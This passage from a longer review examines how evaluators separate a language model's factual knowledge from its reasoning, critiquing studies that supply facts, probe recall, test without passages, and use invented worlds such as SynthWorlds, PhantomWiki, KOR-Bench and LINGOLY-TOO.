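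Some of the remaining failures may come from flaws in the test. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent failures and attributed 28% to scoring or formatting. One of their sample questions asks which of four events fell between 1918 and 1969. It is meant to have one right answer, but both the Cuban Missile Crisis and the discovery of penicillin fit. If the real test has questions like this, a model could know every date, reason perfectly and still be marked wrong.

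### Clinical rules that models accept but don't apply

The gap is much larger in medicine. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) gave six models short clinical descriptions, each followed by a statement, and asked whether the description entailed the statement, contradicted it or left it open. The test had four kinds of task, with ten examples of each, and every model answered each example ten times.

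One example describes wounds treated with silver sulfadiazine, 8 of 20 of which healed within two weeks of treatment, and pairs this description with the statement that the drug speeds up healing. The description mentions no untreated wounds for comparison, so it can't support that statement. Each example also comes with two true-or-false probes, one correct and one incorrect. The correct probe for this example is that the result doesn't prove the drug effective because there is no comparison group.

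The models averaged 92% on the probes but only 25% on the main tasks, according to the paper, though the scores in its table average 21%. The table below gives the accuracy of the strongest and weakest kinds of model in the test, OpenAI's o3 and Llama 3.2 3B, when they were asked to answer directly.

| Task | o3, main task | o3, probes | Llama, main task | Llama, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling cause from correlation | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
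| Checking drug, dose and patient together | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Judging a doctor's claim against the evidence | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Judging risk | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

Jullien and colleagues conclude that models have the clinical knowledge but lack the structured internal representations needed to use it. The wound example is some evidence of unused knowledge. One answer took the 40% healing rate as support for faster healing, although models almost always accepted the principle about comparison groups when a probe stated it.

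But o3's scores of zero are suspicious. Random guessing among three labels would get about a third right, so a score of zero means o3's answers consistently differed from the answer key, and the key itself is questionable. The paper defines a contradiction as two statements that can't both be true. Silver sulfadiazine could speed up healing and 8 of 20 wounds could still heal in two weeks, so the right label is "neutral", which the paper's discussion also treats as correct. But the template for these examples gives the label as "contradiction". If the scoring followed the template, models lost points for correctly answering "neutral".

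The probes were also easier than the main task because they gave the model the key fact. In one case, a patient with severe kidney disease takes a high dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. The probe includes the fact that her kidney function makes this dose dangerous, so the model only has to agree. In the main task, it has to think of the danger unprompted. A model that passes the probe but fails the task may therefore have failed to recall the fact, and the study's results don't distinguish this from a failure to reason.

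### Facts that don't appear in the reasoning

TRACK, the benchmark behind *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, has better probes because the model must produce the fact itself. It contains 500 questions built from Wikipedia's database, 500 programming problems and 500 maths problems, which need about four or five facts each. The researchers asked each model for each fact ten times and counted the fact as known if the correct answer came up most often. The models were Llama 3.2, Qwen-3, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, all from 2024 or 2025. Most facts were either solidly known or not known at all.

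The researchers then supplied the facts the model lacked and had a judge model check whether the written reasoning included each needed fact. Across the three sets, 8–15% of the facts were the first to be left out of a solution, and once one was left out, later ones often were too. The model had known some of the omitted facts without being told.

That is evidence of known facts going unused, but the method probably exaggerates how often this happens. When Qwen-3 1.7B switched to longer thinking on the maths problems, its correct answers rose from 57.6% to 75.6%, while the share of its solutions containing every needed fact fell from 66.8% to 19.3%. The model probably used many of the facts without stating them where the judge could see them, since it is unlikely to have solved more problems by using far fewer facts. Two other judge models rated only 88% of the listed facts as necessary,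 so leaving one out isn't always a mistake.

The published scores allow a further calculation, the accuracy of solutions in which every needed fact appeared:

| Model and task | Solutions with every fact | Correct solutions with every fact | Accuracy given every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, Wikipedia | 82.6% | 80.5% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, maths | 87.2% | 86.4% | 99% |
| o4-mini, programming | 77.0% | 40.6% | 53% |

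The first two models almost never failed once they were given the facts. In programming, o4-mini failed nearly half the time, presumably because knowing how each function works is only a small part of writing a correct program.

Supplying the facts helped Qwen-3 and GPT-4.1-mini enormously on the Wikipedia questions, and most of the declines in programming and maths are smaller than the margins of error. These results don't strongly support the abstract's emphasis on supplied facts making models worse. The paper's other conclusion, that models can use every fact and still go wrong, does follow, mainly from the programming results.

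### Knowing a whole set

*KnowledgeBerg*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses questions that depend on a complete set, such as the 88 constellations, and divides failures into three stages. Completeness is whether the model has the whole set, awareness is whether it recognises that the question requires the set, and application is whether it then sorts, counts or compares the members correctly. A failure of awareness is similar to a failure of recall.

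To measure completeness, the researchers asked 11 open models to list the members of each set. They scored the lists by F1, which combines the share of the set that a model listed with the share of its list that was correct. The scores ranged from 5 to 37 out of 100. Higher list scores did not go with higher accuracy on the questions. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest accuracy, 44%, but scored only 12 on the lists, while Mistral-Small-24B scored 33 on the lists and answered 20% of the questions correctly. Across individual questions, the correlation between list score and accuracy was almost exactly zero.

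The listing task is a poor probe, so this is weak evidence that knowing the set hardly matters. Listing a set is harder than answering many of the questions, which offer eight to ten options. A model might remember that one group of constellations is larger than another without being able to name every member. The lists therefore probably understate what models know, whereas the clinical probes overstated it.

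The researchers are right that missing knowledge can't explain everything, but the test in which they supplied the sets supports this much more strongly than the lack of correlation does. The models had the facts in that test and still got more than half of the questions wrong, even when they also reasoned step by step, so they weren't using the facts correctly.

The researchers also sorted 100 errors by Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model that answered 65% of the questions correctly with step-by-step reasoning. They attributed 42 errors to completeness, 38 to application and 17 to awareness, and the other 3 to flaws in the questions or scoring. Because the model wasn't given the sets, the sample shows that missing members remained a common problem even for a better reasoner.

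### Stored facts that don't come to mind

Calderon and colleagues, who found that strong models fail to recall many facts they have encoded, also examined which facts these tend to be.

A subject's popularity affected whether Gemini 3 Pro could recall a fact much more than whether it had encoded it. The model had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Smaller models still lack many of the facts. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%.

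A model can also find a fact easier to recall in one direction than the other, which researchers call the reversal curse. Models learn by predicting each word from the words before it. If most pages mention Oasis before the club where the band played its first gig, the model gets much more practice recalling the club from the band than the band from the club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the order of the original text and 74% in reverse.

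In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the model has the link in both directions but fails to recall it in one. But a multiple-choice question lists several bands, so the model can check each one in the familiar direction by recalling where that band first played. The result shows that the fact is stored, but not whether it is stored in a form the model can use in reverse.

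A model may recall a particular fact under one wording of a question and not another, even if neither style of wording works better on average. In 104 comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that copied the source's phrasing and more natural ones. But when Yu and colleagues required consistent answers across several wordings, they had to discard 15–44% of the questions whose facts models had seemed to know from a single sub-question. The models in this second study were also much smaller, so their recall was probably less stable.

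### Does thinking improve recall?

Reasoning helps models even with questions that need only one fact and no working out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*, comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that they rarely or never produced with it off, even in 100 attempts.

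Part of the benefit came from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. On one set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler, and on a second set it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. The model's normal reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% in a separate analysis, so the filler seems to have provided most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy.

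The content of the reasoning helped as well, especially over many attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got the right one when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers then removed any statement that gave away the answer from that reasoning, put the remaining facts in the prompt and switched reasoning off. The model still answered correctly. They call this factual priming. This example is imperfect because a list of the first nine kings also spares the model from counting, but lists of related facts helped more than filler of the same length across both sets of questions.

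Recalling related facts can reduce a model's accuracy when it makes them up. In the first set, 41.4% of reasoning chains with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

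Models don't necessarily make full use of reasoning to recall facts by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that preventing them from reasoning lowered recall by 6.9% on average. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by 0.8%, even though these models already reasoned before answering.

A more specific instruction can help a model recall much more. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked models what various medical codes stand for. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, beat the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 by 23.7 percentage points. When the prompt told both models to work down through the coding system, from chapter to section to code, the gap shrank to 7.5 points. DeepSeek-V3 evidently had many of the codes in its weights but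 didn't retrieve them when it answered directly.

### Does reinforcement learning improve recall?

Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in several ways, so comparing the two can't show what reinforcement learning does by itself. In the same study, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on obscure facts it didn't know, then tested it on better-known facts it had failed to recall in three attempts. The two groups of facts involved different relations, so the training couldn't have taught it the answers. Recall rose from 0% to 10.1%. Some of that gain could be luck, because the researchers picked facts on which the model scored zero. But ordinary training on the same material, where the model copies correct answers, raised recall to only 1%, which suggests that luck played a small part.

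Reinforcement learning can improve recall even in models that answer without a chain of thought. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for correct short answers, and removed test questions that asked for a fact used in training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 30.2% to 46.4% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 21.4% to 34.1%. Some of the improvement may come from learning what kind of answer the scoring accepts, though the gains carried over to other sets of questions.

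Two findings suggest that the training mostly made stored facts easier to reach. Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question. Among the questions a model initially got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those where the correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, but only 6–13% of those where it had never appeared. Given 256 attempts, the untrained model could also usually produce the facts that the trained model gave on its first attempt. Training made no real difference on SimpleQA, a much harder set on which the models started at around 4–5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the method struggles when a model almost never produces the right answer, because there is little to reward.

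If a model is allowed to think before answering the full question but not before answering the knowledge probes, the probes will miss facts that it can recall only by thinking. The model will then seem to solve problems without the knowledge they require. Evaluators can avoid this by using the same thinking setting for both.

### Lucky guesses and easier questions

Conditional accuracy can be misleading when a model can pass the probes by guessing. Suppose a model knows half the facts and guesses on the others, and every probe has four options. It passes 62.5% of the probes, and a fifth of those passes are lucky guesses. If each question needs two facts, 36% of the questions for which the model passes both probes involve at least one lucky guess. Its failures on those questions will be mistaken for bad reasoning. Requiring the model to pass a second, differently worded probe for each fact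 would cut the 36% to about 11%, if the guesses are independent. Repeating the same probe may not help, because a model often repeats its guess.

In the study by Yu and colleagues, relying on a single sub-question raised the apparent rate of reasoning failure by 2.5 to 9.8 points. But strict checks leave fewer questions to analyse. Three models that had not been trained to follow instructions passed the checks for fewer than five questions at every number of facts, so the results support no conclusion about their reasoning.

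Even with perfect probes, the facts a model knows tend to be about popular subjects, and questions about those subjects may be easier for other reasons. The training text may have combined the same two facts, or even included the whole question. In the worked example, the model scored 75% with full knowledge and 25% without it, but part of that 50-point difference could come from the first group's questions being easier. Supplying the missing facts for the second group would show how much of the difference goes away.

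The problem gets worse when evaluators compare models, because each model knows different facts. Suppose two models reason equally well, and with full knowledge each would correctly answer 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. The first knows the facts for only 100 easy questions, so its conditional accuracy is 90%. The second knows the facts for the same 100 and for 200 hard ones, so it scores 70%. The more knowledgeable model looks like the worse reasoner. Comparing the two only on the 100 questions whose facts both know corrects this, but it leaves out all the hard questions, which are the most likely to show a real difference in reasoning.

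## Testing with invented facts, and without the passage

Models with different factual knowledge are hard to compare. An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking about something new to every model, such as an invented game, and including its rules in the text. Barnes and colleagues invented the planet Gan for the same reason.

Invented facts also guard against mistaking memory for understanding. A model trained on thousands of game reports might correctly answer that the crowd was cheering a run without using the detail about the runner on third. A quick check is to hide the sentence about Ruiz and ask only, "Why did the home crowd cheer when Ruiz flied out?" If the model still mentions a run, its first answer was weak evidence that it had understood the text.

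### Answering without reading

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran an early version of this check on five popular sets of reading questions. They trained small neural networks on each set, then trained them again with the passages or the questions scrambled.

In one set, the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences from a story and picks the missing word in the next sentence from ten choices. When the missing word was a verb, one kind of network scored 52.5% with the story and 55.7% without it, so the incomplete sentence evidently held enough information for that score. Some networks also did well without the right question. On four of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of machine-written stories, a network scored above 80% after Kaushik and Lipton shuffled the questions.

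Reading the passage mattered much more for a set of CNN news stories, where accuracy fell from 77.8% to 25.6% without it. That set uses neutral labels in place of names, so networks couldn't use what they had learned about particular people. On SQuAD, another set, the score fell from 79.1% to 4%, but that exaggerates how much the passage mattered, because the network had to pick its answer from random words and could fail even on a question whose answer was easy to guess.

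These networks learned mostly from the question sets, so they were exploiting habits in how people or programs had written the questions. A modern language model can do the same and can also draw on many facts from outside the question sets. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) uses the term "zero comprehension" for the extreme case, in which world knowledge is enough to answer the question without any of the text.

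### Texts from the training data

*LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models without showing them the passages. GPT-4o still gave exactly the right answer to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA and 35% in 2WikiMultihopQA, two sets that require combining facts from several documents. It got 27% right on Musique, which is newer and ties each question more tightly to its documents. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, got 26%, 24% and 9% on the same three sets.

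The problem is worse with famous books. In *OWL* (2025), models had to restore a character's name that had been removed from a passage. They often succeeded with well-known works such as *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men*, but scored near zero on less prominent ones. A model's answers about Alice are therefore weak evidence of how well it would understand an unfamiliar novel.

Evaluators can use text that is too recent for any model to have seen. *OKBench* (2025) builds questions automatically from fresh news. People got only 10% right before reading the articles, while most models above 3 or 4 billion parameters scored nearly perfectly with the article in the prompt. However, later models may train on these questions, which would make them less useful for this test.

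### Subtracting the score without the text

An evaluator can ask every question twice, with and without the text, and subtract:

gain from the text = accuracy with the text − accuracy without it

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5 in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*. The last column below shows the gain divided by the errors GPT-5 made without the text, the same calculation as the recovered share for supplied facts.

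| Question set | Without the text | With the text | Gain (points) | Share of errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0% | 83.8% | 33.8 | 68% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 62.9% | 82.9% | 20.0 | 54% |
| QASC (science questions) | 75.0% | 93.0% | 18.0 | 72% |

GPT-5 could already answer most of the science questions without the text, so its gain there was the smallest, but the text fixed the largest share of its errors.

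Neither figure shows whether GPT-5 used the text on the questions it could already answer. To test for this in other models, Fang and colleagues kept the passages unchanged and had GPT-4o rewrite HotpotQA questions so that the original answer should be wrong. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer 40% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 18% of the time. Fang and colleagues attribute this to memory, but the original answer was also in the passage, so a model that misread the altered question could have found it there.

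### Swapping the names

If a text is about invented people and places, remembering facts about real ones doesn't help a model answer questions about it. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini replace each name in a question and its documents with an invented name of the same type, so a composer became an invented composer and a city became an invented city. They then tried each new question three times without the documents and discarded it if any attempt succeeded.

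Without the text, GPT-5's scores on the three sets fell to 1.4%, 11.4% and 14.0%, so the swap removed most of the help from memory. But the published figures imply that its scores with the text also fell, from 83.8% to 43.2% on HotpotQA and from 82.9% to 57.1% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Liu and colleagues say their method preserves the difficulty of the reasoning, because they check that each new question links its facts in the same pattern as the old one. That check can't detect a rewritten question that has become vague or a document that no longer supports the answer. Removing the questions a model could guess also leaves a harder set. GPT-5 may have relied on memory even with the original documents, but attributing the 40-point fall on HotpotQA to that would require better evidence that the new questions work.

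Swaps can also make the documents contradict one another. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) point out in *PhantomWiki* that anyone who changes Mozart's birth year to 2025 must also edit Beethoven's article, because it may mention that the two could have met.

### The baseball question in two versions

A real question and an invented version of it can reveal more than either alone, if both require the same reasoning. Here is the question about Ruiz with its rules supplied, followed by a version about an invented game called velk.

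- *Real:* A baseball team's turn ends after three outs. If a fielder catches the ball, the batter is out, but a runner may then set off for the next base. A runner who gets from third base to home scores a run. With one out and a runner on third, Ruiz of the home team hit the ball to the far edge of the field, where a fielder caught it, and the crowd cheered. Why?
- *Invented:* A velk side's turn ends after three falls. If a warden catches the disc, the striker falls, but a carrier may then set off for the next post. A carrier who gets from the third post to the hearth scores a mark. With one fall and a carrier at the third post, Oru of the home side hit the disc to the far edge of the field, where a warden caught it, and the crowd cheered. Why?

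A model can give four patterns of answers:

| Real | Invented | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model can combine the rules with the play and doesn't need memories of baseball. |
| Right | Wrong | The model relied on memories of baseball, or the strange words confused it. |
| Wrong | Right | The model can reason from the rules, but something it remembers about baseball got in the way. |
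| Wrong | Wrong | The model lost part of the text or failed to combine the parts. |

In the third pattern, the model might have read so often about crowds applauding a fine catch that it stopped looking for another reason. The fourth could come from a failure of reading or of reasoning, but not from a missing rule, because both versions state the rules.

Even the first pattern leaves some doubt, because Velk is baseball with the words changed, and a model might recognise it. Changing one of Velk's rules would make recognising baseball less useful to the model, but the two versions might then need different reasoning.

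The result on one pair could be luck, so evaluators need many pairs. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs and gets both versions right in 60, only the real one in 20, only the invented one in 5, and neither in 15. It scores 80% on the real versions and 65% on the invented ones, a gap of 15 points. The gap alone doesn't show the 5 pairs in which real knowledge may have done harm. If the model had gotten only the real version right in 10 pairs and only the invented one right in another 10, the gap would be zero even though changing the names had affected a fifth of the pairs.

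### SynthWorlds

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built pairs like this on a large scale in *SynthWorlds*. They took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, and used a language model to rename everything that had a proper name. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent. Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They shifted all dates by the same amount so that parents stayed older than their children.

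A language model then wrote more than 6,000 articles about the invented world. Afterwards, the researchers put the real names back to make the second set. This order kept the model from adding extra facts, since it had none about Metrovale to add.

The researchers wrote 1,200 questions in both versions, each requiring two to four facts from different articles. One question is "Who is the city where Ryan Reynolds was born named after?" The answer is George Vancouver. In the invented world, Derek Veylan was born in Metronis, which is named after Altheon Metronis. The table gives GPT-5-mini's scores, which include partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

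| What GPT-5-mini could use | Real | Invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No articles | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Articles from one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Articles from repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| All the needed articles, among ten | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

With every needed article in the prompt, GPT-5-mini did at least as well in the invented world as in the real one. The other models tested this way, all from 2025, did clearly better in the invented world: Gemini 2.0 Flash by 4.9 points, gpt-oss-120b by 9.2 and gpt-oss-20b by 10.3. So these models didn't need prior knowledge of people and places to combine facts about them. Gu and colleagues suggest that what the models already knew about the real world distracted them from the articles. Real people and places also tend to have several names, and a model would lose marks for using a different one from the article. This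 could hardly happen with invented names.

The gap was large only when articles were missing. Gu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the search system, which found 56% of the needed articles in the real world and 45% in the invented one after a single search. But the model could also fill in a missing article about Vancouver from memory, which it couldn't do for Metronis. GPT-5-mini's scores with all the articles rule out the conclusion that it reasons half as well about unfamiliar things, which an evaluator might have drawn from the scores of 49.8 and 24.4 alone.

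Gu and colleagues also had models navigate from one article to another by clicking links. When GPT-5-mini could see only the link names, it reached its target 50.8% of the time in the real world and 19.8% in the invented one. When it could also read the articles, it succeeded 52.3% and 30.6% of the time. Even then, in 35% of its real-world steps, it mentioned something that hadn't appeared on any page it had visited. A model that knows Ghent is in Belgium can sensibly use that to choose a link to Brussels, so the gap between the two worlds measures how much knowledge helps with exploring and isn't evidence that the model failed to understand the invented pages.

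### PhantomWiki

Gong and colleagues use only invented facts. Their program makes up a population of any size, with family trees, friendships, jobs and hobbies, and writes a short article about each person from fixed templates. It then generates questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" and works out every correct answer by logic. Each evaluation can use a new population, so a model cannot have memorised the facts beforehand.

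The program can make a question harder by adding relationships, which adds reasoning steps, or independently by adding people, which gives the model more to read. The table shows scores when the prompt includes every article and worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | 50 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 52.4 | 19.7 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.4 | 26.0 |
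| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 34.6 | 25.2 |

DeepSeek-R1-32B and GPT-4o did about equally well with 50 people. With 500, DeepSeek's score fell by 33 points and GPT-4o's by 10. The same generator produced the questions at both sizes, so most of DeepSeek's extra errors were probably reading failures. A test of one size would have missed the difference between the two models.

When the articles covered 50 invented people, all four models answered one-step questions almost perfectly and got worse with each added step. Gong and colleagues conclude that models struggle with reasoning. That conclusion was fair for these models, which date from 2024 and January 2025, but the researchers cut every response off at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1-32B may have reached that limit before it finished answering the longest questions. The test also still requires some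 background knowledge, such as that a nephew is a sibling's son, because the articles mention only immediate family.

### KOR-Bench

In velk, the words are new but the rules are familiar. In *KOR-Bench*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) made up or altered the rules. They wrote 125 rules, each with ten questions, in five categories: arithmetic with new symbols, logic, ciphers, puzzles, and stories set in worlds that work differently from ours. The prompt gives the full rule, sometimes thousands of characters long, so a model shouldn't need to have seen it before.

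OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 72.9% overall, compared with 59.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 58.0% for GPT-4o. On ciphers, o1-preview scored 82.8% and GPT-4o 42.8%. Since all the models got the same rules, missing facts can't easily explain that difference.

The story questions show how often models answer from real-world knowledge instead of the story. Ma and colleagues wrote them so that the correct answer in the story differs from the one in real life, and counted how often models chose the real-life answer. GPT-4o got 92.0% of the questions right and gave the real-life answer to 4.8%, so real-life answers made up 60% of its errors. They made up 72% of o1-preview's errors. A test with only real-world questions would have marked those answers correct.

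### LINGOLY-TOO

The UK Linguistics Olympiad gives school students sentences in a language they don't know, with translations, and asks them to work out the grammar and translate new sentences. These puzzles need no knowledge of the language, but a model that already knows it can skip the reasoning. *LINGOLY*, a test that uses such puzzles, allowed for this by comparing each score with the model's score without the example sentences. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later disguised the languages instead.

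They changed the spelling in 82 puzzles, using rules that an expert wrote for each language. Swapping letters at random would have ruined many puzzles. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*, so the new spelling has to keep *e* paired with *i* and *o* with *u*. Each puzzle had up to six respelled versions, and two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed on a sample that the same steps still led to the solution.

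The best of 15 models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles. On the disguised versions, the top score was 0.48, from GPT-5. The losses tended to be largest for widely spoken languages, such as Japanese (0.59) and Italian (0.57), which is good evidence that models had been using their knowledge of the language. Memory of the published puzzles probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since scores fell by a similar amount on five puzzles from 2025 that weren't yet online.

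Khouja and colleagues describe reasoning as "brittle" in the models they tested, partly because GPT-5's score fell to 0.29 when they counted only its worst result across the disguised versions of each question. Random slips would also lower that figure, since a model has six chances to make one. Models have also improved a great deal since then. According to *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), frontier models reached medal level on unreleased linguistics-olympiad problems, marked by the same jury that marks the human contestants. Because the problems were new, the models could not have remembered the solutions, but they may have known something about the languages, which were not disguised as they were in Khouja's test.

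### Is the invented version simply harder?

A model might do worse on an invented text because the text is strange, regardless of what the model knows about the real world. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes a "content effect", in which models reason less well about abstract or unfamiliar topics. Strange spelling could also cause trouble, because models read text in tokens, and the tokenizer may split a made-up word into unhelpful pieces.

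Khouja and colleagues tested for this problem by separating the letters with dashes or making the model read them one at a time. Neither change raised the scores of Aya-23-35B, an older multilingual model, so the researchers concluded that tokens weren't the cause. But Aya scored only 0.087 on the original puzzles and 0.050 on the disguised ones. With dashes, the scores were 0.051 and 0.045, so the gap nearly disappeared. Because Aya fails almost every puzzle either way, its results can't show whether tokens were the cause.

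The choice of new words also matters. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports a test in which models worked out the state of a game several moves ahead. Changing the words in the rules lowered scores only mildly, with the largest drop for ordinary dictionary words and the smallest for random strings. This suggests that misleading meanings are a bigger problem than unfamiliarity. By that reasoning, "carrier" and "hearth" are poor choices for velk, because both already mean something. But in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023), ChatGPT did worse with random strings than with plain labels such as "r1".

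Conflict with known facts also matters when answers are swapped. Fang and colleagues rewrote the key evidence in HotpotQA passages to contradict models' likely prior knowledge, in one example changing "Dubai" to "Mars". Scores fell further than when they substituted a random alternative. The extra loss shows how well a model can set aside its prior knowledge, which is a separate ability from reasoning.

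Some disguises add steps to the question. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports average drops of 41–49% on disguised logic questions for models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one question, the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 become Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, so the model has to turn the planets back into numbers before it can continue the series. A model could reason equally well in both versions and still make more mistakes in the disguised one because it has more steps.

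### What a gap between the versions measures

If the two versions really do need the same steps, a gap between them combines three effects:

gap = help from real knowledge − interference from real knowledge + cost of the strange wording

A positive gap therefore doesn't measure memory alone. Testing people who have no relevant knowledge is one way to estimate how much strange wording lowers scores. Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 people, each of whom saw either an original or a disguised version. The disguise lowered their scores by 5.7 points. On the same six puzzles, it lowered the models' average by 8.6 points, but the reasoning models' average by only 5.8.

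For reasoning models, then, strangeness alone could explain the whole loss on those puzzles. This may not hold for the other 76, which are mostly harder and include the languages with the largest losses. A disguise may also make puzzles harder for people and models for different reasons. Still, a human comparison is much better than assuming that the wording has no effect, and few studies include one.

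The score on the invented version is a better guide to reasoning than the gap between the two scores, provided that the prompt contains every needed fact and isn't so long that the model loses track of it. The gap can be near zero because the model fails both versions, and it can be large even when the model reasons well. Comparing the two versions, like supplying the facts, can't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or fails to recall it.

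### Reasoning is learned too

A reader can't rely on known facts about particular people and places in an invented world, but still needs a lot of general knowledge. To understand the turtles on Gan, a child has to know what ice does to people's feet. Gu and colleagues deliberately keep general knowledge, such as that hospitals have doctors and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. A model also learns methods of reasoning from its training text, just as it learns facts.

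Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced where such methods come from. They estimated how strongly each document in a sample of the training data had influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents, but a document that influenced the answer to one simple maths problem often influenced answers to others of the same type. Many of these documents demonstrated a method, such as a formula or a piece of code.

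This supports the objection that no reasoning test is free of knowledge. But it also supports separating reasoning from knowledge, because a method that works on many problems is different from a fact that answers one question. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a general strategy rather than retrieving answers, though their evidence covers only three simple maths tasks and fairly small models. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), which trained models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, also supports the separation. What the models learned from the abstract data complemented what they learned from language, code and maths. Since that data contained no facts about the world, the benefit must have come from something more like method.

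A failure on an invented task can therefore mean that a model never learned the right method. In KOR-Bench, 16 models failed nearly every time at some steps of the hardest ciphers, such as rotating letters or filling a grid under special conditions. The models were given the rules but may have had little training in moving letters around. An evaluator could train a model on other ciphers that use grids and then test it on a new one. A sharp rise in its score would be evidence that it first failed because it hadn't learned the method, rather than because of a fixed limit on its reasoning.

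## Sorting questions, grading reasoning steps and looking inside the model

Supplying facts, quizzing a model and inventing worlds all require new questions or altered prompts. Other researchers keep the test as it is and look for the cause of an error in the question's wording, the model's written reasoning, or the numbers inside the model.

### Sorting the questions

Some exam questions require only a fact, such as which element causes "blind staggers" in livestock. Others describe a patient. In one, a mechanic repairing a neighbour's tractor becomes short of breath, with wheezing and tiny pupils. The reader has to infer pesticide poisoning, which the question never mentions, before choosing a treatment.

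In *Reasoning or Knowledge*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, PubMedBERT, to separate these two kinds of question, using examples that medical experts had labelled. The model classified only 32.8% of 12,609 questions from 11 medical and biological benchmarks as needing multi-step reasoning.

Their 2025 preprint, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, tested the classifier on 100 questions, half of each kind. It matched the experts' labels 81% of the time. Another medical expert matched them 79% of the time, so people don't always agree on the boundary either. A rule based only on the question's word count reached 72%, so a long question about a memorised fact could easily end up in the wrong group.

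The 32.8% is therefore a rough estimate. If the classifier mislabels 19% of each kind, the true share is nearer 22%. The figure also depends on the choice of benchmarks, whose shares ranged from 4% for PubMedQA to 98% for MedBullets. Giving each benchmark equal weight raises the average to 41%. Even whole benchmarks are hard to classify. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, count PubMedQA as a reasoning benchmark because its answers must be inferred from a research paper's abstract.

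Every model did worse on the reasoning-heavy questions:

| Model | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% | 14.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (a medical model) | 56.9% | 44.8% | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4% | 36.0% | 12.4 |

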